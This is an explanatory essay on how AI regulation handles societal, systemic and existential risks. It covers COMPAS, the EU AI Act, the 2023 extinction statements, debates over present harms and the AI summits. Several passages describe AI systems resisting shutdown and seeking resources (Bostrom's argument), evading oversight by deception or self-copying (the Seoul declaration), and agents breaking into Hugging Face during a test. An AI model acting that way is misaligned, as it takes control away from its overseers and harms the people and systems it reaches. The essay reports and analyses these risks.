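# Systemic and existential risks in AI regulation: cyber offense and defense, democracy, economic stability, concentrated power and human agency

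## From harm to individuals to harm to society

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The first rules dealt mostly with harm to identifiable people, such as a biased decision, a breach of privacy or an injury from an unsafe product. Since about 2023, lawmakers have also debated, and partly regulated, dangers to whole societies. These include AI that helps attackers more than defenders, weakened elections, economic instability, excessive concentration of power and a loss of human influence over important decisions. Some people also include human extinction. Much of the newer concern is about general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and are built into many companies' products.

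Individual harm here means damage to an identifiable person who could complain or sue, such as someone wrongly refused credit. Societal harm means damage to an interest that people hold in common, such as fair elections. It can exist even when no single person can show a loss, which makes it difficult for legal systems that act only when a victim comes forward.

### Scores, faces and personal data

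The best-known early case concerned COMPAS, a program that courts in several US states use to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of the white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of the black defendants.

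Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. The same data offer the company some support, because a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with such a score, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) traced the dispute to different ideas of what makes an algorithm fair. One standard is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and another is that mistakes should fall equally on everyone. When two groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in Broward County, an imperfect score cannot in general meet both standards.

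A Wisconsin judge cited a high COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to eight years and six months. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016 and let judges consider the scores, but it set limits that apply at each defendant's hearing. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report to the judge must carry a written warning about the tool.

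In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products had to label each face male or female, which is a different task from identifying the person and easier to check. Overall accuracy was 88 to 94 percent, but error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, while no product exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to report accuracy for each subgroup, so that the overall average would not hide high error rates for some groups.

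Privacy law also centered on the individual. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see, correct, and erase data about them, and to refuse certain decisions made by a machine alone. All of this early work involves an affected person, a system that someone can test, and a company or authority that can answer for it. Some writers already found this approach too narrow. *The Data Delusion*, published in July 2020 by the philanthropic organization Luminate, compared personal data to carbon dioxide. An algorithm can sort a person into a group using what other people have disclosed, which leaves everyone, in the paper's words, "prisoners of other people's consent."

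### The AI Act as product-safety law

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* bases the proposal mainly on the EU's power to keep its internal market working. The proposal follows the model of EU law on toys, machinery and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and authorities monitor the market afterwards.

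The Commission sorted AI by use. It would ban a few practices outright. High-risk uses would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and pass a conformity assessment before sale. Some other systems would only have to make disclosures, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, and the rest could follow voluntary codes. A use was high-risk if it posed a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This approach works reasonably well for a program that screens job applicants, but it is harder to apply to a model with no fixed use, or to an effect that appears only when millions of people use the same product.

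### Harm without a claimant

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond the individual* (2021), divided the harms of AI by whose interests they damage. Suppose the police use a biased face recognition system. A man it wrongly matches to a suspect suffers individual harm. People of color who are subject to the system suffer collective harm, which is the sum of the harms to each of them. Everyone else, including people the cameras never film, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm.

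Smuha holds that this last interest is more than the sum of individual interests, though a skeptic could reply that it is only that sum. Her legal point holds either way, because courts usually require claimants to show a loss of their own, and damage to an institution in which everyone has an equal share rarely counts as one.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Ten million people vote in an election. Without AI influence, 5,010,000 of them would choose candidate A and 4,990,000 would choose candidate B. But four million of A's supporters use an AI assistant whose answers on politics lean very slightly toward B, enough to switch three in every thousand of them, or 12,000 people. B then wins by 4,000 votes, with 5,002,000 to A's 4,998,000.

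Three obstacles that Smuha describes would make it hard for anyone to sue in this case. Nobody can tell which 12,000 people the assistant swayed, and those people probably cannot tell either (the knowledge gap problem). A user who did learn of the assistant's lean could show only a 0.3 percent chance of having voted differently and no financial loss, which would hardly justify a lawyer's fee (the threshold problem). Most users accepted the terms of service and like the product (the egocentrism problem). Candidate A has a real grievance but would face the same trouble with proof. If A had started 200,000 votes ahead instead of 20,000, the assistant would have had the same effect on each user without changing the result, so a regulator who studied the effect on one user would learn little about the danger.

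The 2021 proposal would have been poorly suited to regulating such an assistant. Smuha pointed out that its ban on manipulative AI required "physical or psychological harm" to a person. The Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the risk assessment covered each system separately, leaving out the cumulative effect of wide use. Citizens had no right to complain to the supervisory authority. She did credit the proposal with introducing enforcement by public authorities, an important change because protection no longer depended on victims going to court.

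For the rest, Smuha looked to environmental law, which faced a similar problem with pollution that harms everyone a little. She suggested public impact assessments open to comment, a monitoring body like the European Environment Agency, and rights to information and to a court hearing that do not require proof of personal harm. She acknowledged that harm to society is hard to measure. Inspectors can measure an oil spill, but they have no comparable quantity to measure when the rule of law erodes. She proposed breaking such interests into smaller elements, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. She left open whether the EU's powers over its internal market extend to these measures.

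### Accident, misuse and structure

The assistant in the example could lean toward B because its maker wants B to win, or because the training data tilted its answers without anyone noticing. Competition between companies could also be the cause, if mildly partisan answers keep users coming back and any company that stops giving them loses customers to the others.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called these misuse, accident and structural risk. Discussion of AI at the time centered on the first two, which they thought focused attention on the last step before the damage, when a person abused the technology or a machine failed. Their test is to ask how much the danger would fall if one person involved behaved better. If it would fall a good deal, misuse or accident describes it well, but if it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the incentives everyone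 faces. They compared this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than what triggered the slide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War as a historical example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, although the trains worked and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. A similar risk from AI could come from a surveillance system good enough to find hidden nuclear missiles. A state that feared losing its missiles would feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered this scenario worth studying but said its plausibility was unclear.

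The categories overlap in real cases. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The accident therefore had structural causes, in a loose sense of the word. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah took "structural" more strictly, to suggest that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, which would exclude the Uber crash. The looser usage is probably more helpful to a lawmaker, since fining Uber doesn't rule out a safety rule for all its competitors.

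Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, was also mainly worried about structural effects. On January 29, 2024, Hadfield testified to the Canadian parliamentary committee studying the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. In the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Hadfield said the bill was "focused on individual harms" and so neglected financial instability, election interference and threats to national security, but still urged Parliament to pass it as soon as possible. In a later answer, also on openparliament.ca, Hadfield extended the criticism to the EU. Like Canada, the EU had taken a product-safety approach, in which a company checks whether its own product can cause a given harm. Hadfield was thinking of large numbers of autonomous AI agents that buy, sell and run websites,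 which could together upset a market even if each one passed its check.

Another witness that day, Todd Bailey of Scale AI, a Canadian body that supports industrial AI projects, argued that legislators cannot regulate the unknown. Bailey said that vague rules would drive Canadian companies abroad and that existing laws already applied to AI. This is a strong objection to a general duty to avoid "systemic harm", which no company would know how to obey. It is weaker against Hadfield's requests, which included a mandatory registry and a study by each regulator of how AI affects its field, because governments can collect information before they know exactly what they are looking for.

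Paz (2025) makes a more sweeping version of this complaint in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. Paz argues that companies adapt to risk categories, for example by splitting a system into parts that each fall below a threshold, so regulation moves harm elsewhere without reducing it. The argument is plausible but conceptual, and Paz does not measure how often this happens.

### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

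Laws and research use three terms for large dangers, which people often use interchangeably. Systemic risk, in the final EU AI Act, is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, where the term is older, it means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, and "financial systemic risk" avoids the confusion. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster above a stated size, which US state laws define by deaths, injuries or dollars of damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

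The definitions therefore use different criteria: the source of the danger, the size of the damage, and whether humanity could ever recover. Some invented cases show where the definitions give different results.

| Case | Systemic (EU sense) | Catastrophic | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading general-purpose model slowly erodes trust in elections | Yes | No, if the damage never shows up as deaths, injuries or dollars | No, if a country can recover |
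| A specialized program for running a power grid fails and hundreds die | No, since no general-purpose model is involved | Yes, by size | No |
| Attackers use a leading general-purpose model to build a weapon that kills thousands | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small group uses such models to seize power over the world for good, with little bloodshed | Yes | Possibly not | Yes |

Extinction caused by a leading general-purpose model would fall under all three.

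*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews the academic literature as of November 2024. It screens 1,781 documents by title and abstract, analyzes 86 of them, and identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to it. The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. Discrimination, the subject of the COMPAS and face analysis studies, appears here as a large-scale problem. Several of the sources resemble Smuha's obstacles, including harm that is hard to perceive, effects that accumulate, and unclear responsibility.

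Uuk and colleagues adopted the AI Act's definition but searched more broadly. Their search terms included "structural", "societal", "catastrophic" and "existential" as well as "systemic", and documents that discussed AI in general could qualify. They described this first version as a rapid review, with fuller coding to follow. They listed the categories alphabetically and did not judge how plausible any of the risks was, so inclusion among the 13 shows that researchers had written about a risk, not how likely it is.

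## The 2023 statement on extinction and the dispute over present harms

In 1950, Alan Turing raised the fear that machines could take control from people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it into a detailed argument after 2000. The fear became part of ordinary politics only in 2023, after many leading AI researchers signed two public appeals. The appeals also started a continuing dispute about whether talk of extinction helps or hinders the regulation of AI that people already use.

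### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that the labs followed them.

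The letter covered more than extinction. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, take over jobs, even fulfilling ones, or one day outnumber and replace people. They wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. They also wanted institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter later passed 31,000 signatures, but the leading labs did not pause.

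The other appeal, issued on May 30, 2023, was a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories.

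The signatories of this sentence asked for no particular law. The Center for AI Safety explained on the web page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would show how many experts shared that concern. A text this short also committed nobody to anything, so an executive could sign it and keep building larger models. But it helped change what politicians talked about. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the question of extinction reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and that the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

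### The signatories' case

The argument for taking extinction seriously usually rests on two ideas that Bostrom developed, according to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent system will not necessarily have better goals. The second is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. Neither idea requires a machine that hates people. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The pause letter's signatories also claimed that the labs of 2023 were racing to build systems that even their creators could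 not understand or reliably control.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of this outcome. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of 400 million lives. If that estimate is fifty times too high, the expected loss is still eight million lives, which would justify substantial spending on prevention. This reasoning needs care, because a large enough disaster will seem important at almost any probability, even one that has no evidence behind it. It is more persuasive here than in most cases because there is a plausible mechanism and many of the people who build the systems are worried about it.

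Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also noted that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19, and wanted governments to set up institutions for AI before they needed them. The same press release calls it crucial to address the harm AI already does to people, too.

By late 2026 some signatories had moved from warnings to proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. But he still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that making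 the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.

### "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts"

The pause letter's footnotes cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its four listed authors objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They traced the hype to longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions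 today, and called it a dangerous ideology whose followers ignore actual harm.

They named three such harms. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build their products. The spread of synthetic media reproduces oppression and endangers the supply of reliable information. Power is also concentrating in a few hands, which worsens inequality. The last two harms are largely societal, so both sides were concerned about society. They disagreed about how much weight to give to disasters that have not happened.

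Gebru and colleagues also argued that when people describe AI as a "digital mind", they begin to blame it instead of the company that built it. The group wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers and the workers who filter disturbing output from AI systems. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Mitchell also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", a serious flaw in a proposal for a verifiable ban.

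The group's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is slightly overstated, because the signatories asked for liability and watermarks. The claim is correct about exploited workers and about data, which the letter does not mention.

The argument about blame became more pressing in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warned that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents and neglect the test environment and the managers' decisions could end up helping the company defend itself. This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but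 it does not show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can be fully responsible for a system that it failed to control.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

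Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI's largest effects on the economy and society will probably take decades, even if the models improve quickly. They separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products from those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Each step has its own speed limit, and adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work. In a later essay, they used the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

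If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies will have time to adapt. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, to policies that assume a superintelligence nobody can control. One way to protect a power grid, for example, is to keep the most capable models away from attackers, but this works only as long as nobody leaks or copies one. A resilient grid has backups and staff who know how to restart it, which are useful whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they cannot be certain of their predictions, but they argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI does turn out to be normal, because its main dangers would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

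Their essay gives companies no excuse to avoid rules on present harms. A legal review on the site Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. Some critics of AI reject the label anyway. Watters (2026) objected to "normal" as rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

The events of 2026 have changed the position somewhat. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of very sudden progress and saw no need to plan for them. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology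 view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered a middle ground between computer security specialists and the AI safety community, which had largely seen the break-in as a crisis in making AI systems follow human intentions.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a research organization that would, among other things, measure progress toward self-improvement. They still hold that human organizations will set the pace of change, and they call resilience the most neglected defense. They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended work, citing expert reviewers' rejection of research papers by leading AI agents. Such results can go out of date within months if Amodei's description of the pace since the summer is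 accurate.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder problem for them. Slow adoption delays the effects of AI on hospitals and law firms, but these agents caused damage during a company's own test, before any customer had to adopt them. The case for resilience holds up fairly well, because stronger defenses would have helped regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

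Many critics believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The same article adds that people in rich countries choose which fears count, and that poorer countries may pay for the investment that follows. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the policy debate in September 2026, which seems to happen about once a year.

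These critics make a causal claim, which the philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges step by step. In one version of the claim, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment need not reduce attention to those harms. The analysis treats it as a greater concern when technology executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

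Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed, not the tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

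The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. If they distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should fall. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
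| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
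| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only negative effect appeared in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not recur in the larger third study, where all groups considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them.

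This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but it does not cover years of such headlines. More importantly, a person can be very concerned about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it treats the experiments as a complete refutation. Settling the matter would require comparing budgets, hearings and staff before and after 2023.

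Evidence also suggests that campaigners who warn of extinction would do well to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that appeals based on extinction have not produced a lasting public movement.

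However, the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 press release cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since people can worry about an outcome they consider less likely than others.

### Sudden and accumulative catastrophe

Some researchers think the two camps are partly worried about the same thing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites, that present AI can make other existential risks worse by damaging politics and society. Kasirzadeh developed this into a separate kind of existential risk, called accumulative, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Existential risk is usually pictured as decisive,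 with one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects.

Suppose, for illustration, that a society can cope with any shock smaller than 10, and that five separate problems each lower that limit by 1.5. A regulator who studies only one problem will see a limit of 8.5 and may not be alarmed. Together, the five problems lower the limit to 2.5, so a shock of size 3 is enough to cause a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's account, the problems also make one another worse, so the real decline could be steeper than this sum.

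Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a story set in 2040. Faked content and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices give criminals a way into important networks, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of news turn on one another. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

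The difficult step is the last one, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble spreads, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because economies recovered and the connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines. Kasirzadeh does not say how to find the threshold beyond which recovery becomes impossible, but calls for simulations and monitoring that could detect early warning signs.

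Kasirzadeh's framework also connects the two camps only partly, because Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk of AI has existential implications. In this framework, a biased credit score would matter mainly if it helped to weaken society as a whole, whereas for Gebru and colleagues the injustice is reason enough to act. A related argument about gradual disempowerment, the gradual loss of human influence, does not depend on a collapse.

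Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, to guard against a sudden catastrophe. Regulators of separate sectors would share data and look for problems that reinforce each other, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk, to guard against an accumulative one. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the damage adds up to a catastrophe from which humanity could still recover. This version doesn't depend on the unproven claim that the damage would lead to permanent collapse, and it would still give sector regulators a reason to share their data.

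## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have discussed the same dangers at four international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration, which records what governments with very different interests agreed to put in writing. Over the four summits, governments wrote more about jobs and energy and stopped mentioning catastrophe, while the scientists who reviewed the evidence for them gave catastrophic risks more attention.

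### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were concerned about bias, privacy and deceptive content in AI already used in areas such as housing, health and justice. They were also concerned that people might misuse or fail to control "frontier" AI, mainly the most capable general-purpose models. They worried especially about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction, although hundreds of experts had signed the one-sentence statement about it five months earlier.

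At the Seoul summit, governments addressed fewer dangers but described them more specifically. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk: a model might give real help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies on thresholds at which such risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the closest the summits came to a rule, because a threshold gives developers something definite to test for. The ministers also discussed AI's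 energy use and retraining workers, but not cyberattacks or disinformation.

The Paris summit had a much broader program. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes aims to avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on jobs and make its energy use sustainable. The participants welcomed an observatory on energy and planned a network of observatories on employment. The only risks they named were those "to information integrity". They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds promised in Seoul.

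According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), 58 countries, including China, signed the statement in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

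A year later, the United States and the United Kingdom were again among the endorsers, along with China and Russia, when the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi issued its declaration. The list published with the declaration has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. It comes closest to the subject where it calls understanding "potential security aspects" important, and it recommends voluntary measures led by industry. Most of the text is about access to AI, skills, scientific research and economic growth.

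The table shows which subjects governments included as a problem or a task.

| Subject | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or severe harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Biological dangers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | No | No |
| False or deceptive content | Yes | No | Yes | No |
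| Bias | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effects on jobs, or retraining | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market concentration | No | No | Yes | No |
| Access for poorer countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the summits' agenda widened, the most severe dangers disappeared from it. But governments also weakened their treatment of the newer subjects. By New Delhi, they discussed work as a matter of training and energy as a matter of efficiency, and they had dropped market concentration. Bias, the best-documented harm to individuals, had disappeared even earlier. People who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction therefore both lost ground.

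The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with having "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development. There is a good case for this shift, since more than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, compared with under 10 percent in many poorer economies, and a country with little access to AI may reasonably worry more about being left out. But the Bletchley governments covered both access and catastrophic risk in one short document, so addressing development did not require dropping frontier risks. It is more likely that they were dropped because a text for nearly 90 governments keeps only what none of them objects to signing. This explanation fits the American decision to endorse the New Delhi text after rejecting the Paris one, though the fit does not prove why the United States made that decision.

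Declarations are also an imperfect measure of attention to AI risks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and a few jurisdictions began to make such practices legal requirements.

### How the International AI Safety Report changed its scope

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report does not recommend policies, and its writers are independent of the governments that support it.

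The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are the effects of using general-purpose AI widely across the economy and society, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. This category is closer to the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described than to systemic risk under the EU AI Act. For example, a terrorist's use of a model to make a biological weapon can be a systemic risk under the Act, but the Safety Report treats it as malicious use.

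The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) groups systemic risks under six headings: labor markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the field of system safety, calls the report's conclusions "quite comprehensive" but argues that a reliable system is not necessarily safe.

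*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept only labor markets from the first edition's systemic risks and added human autonomy. Systemic risks fell from about 45 percent of the pages on individual risks in the first edition to about 24 percent in the second.

After extensive consultation, the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The report argues that a careful review would be most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and it expects other bodies, including a new United Nations panel, to cover AI's broader effects. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects it dropped.

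This explanation is reasonable for copyright, which has little to do with the frontier, but less so for market concentration, which the footnote does not mention. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford, so market concentration is almost by definition a frontier problem. The Indian technology minister's foreword lists "concentration of power" among the new edition's subjects, although the topic has no heading of its own.

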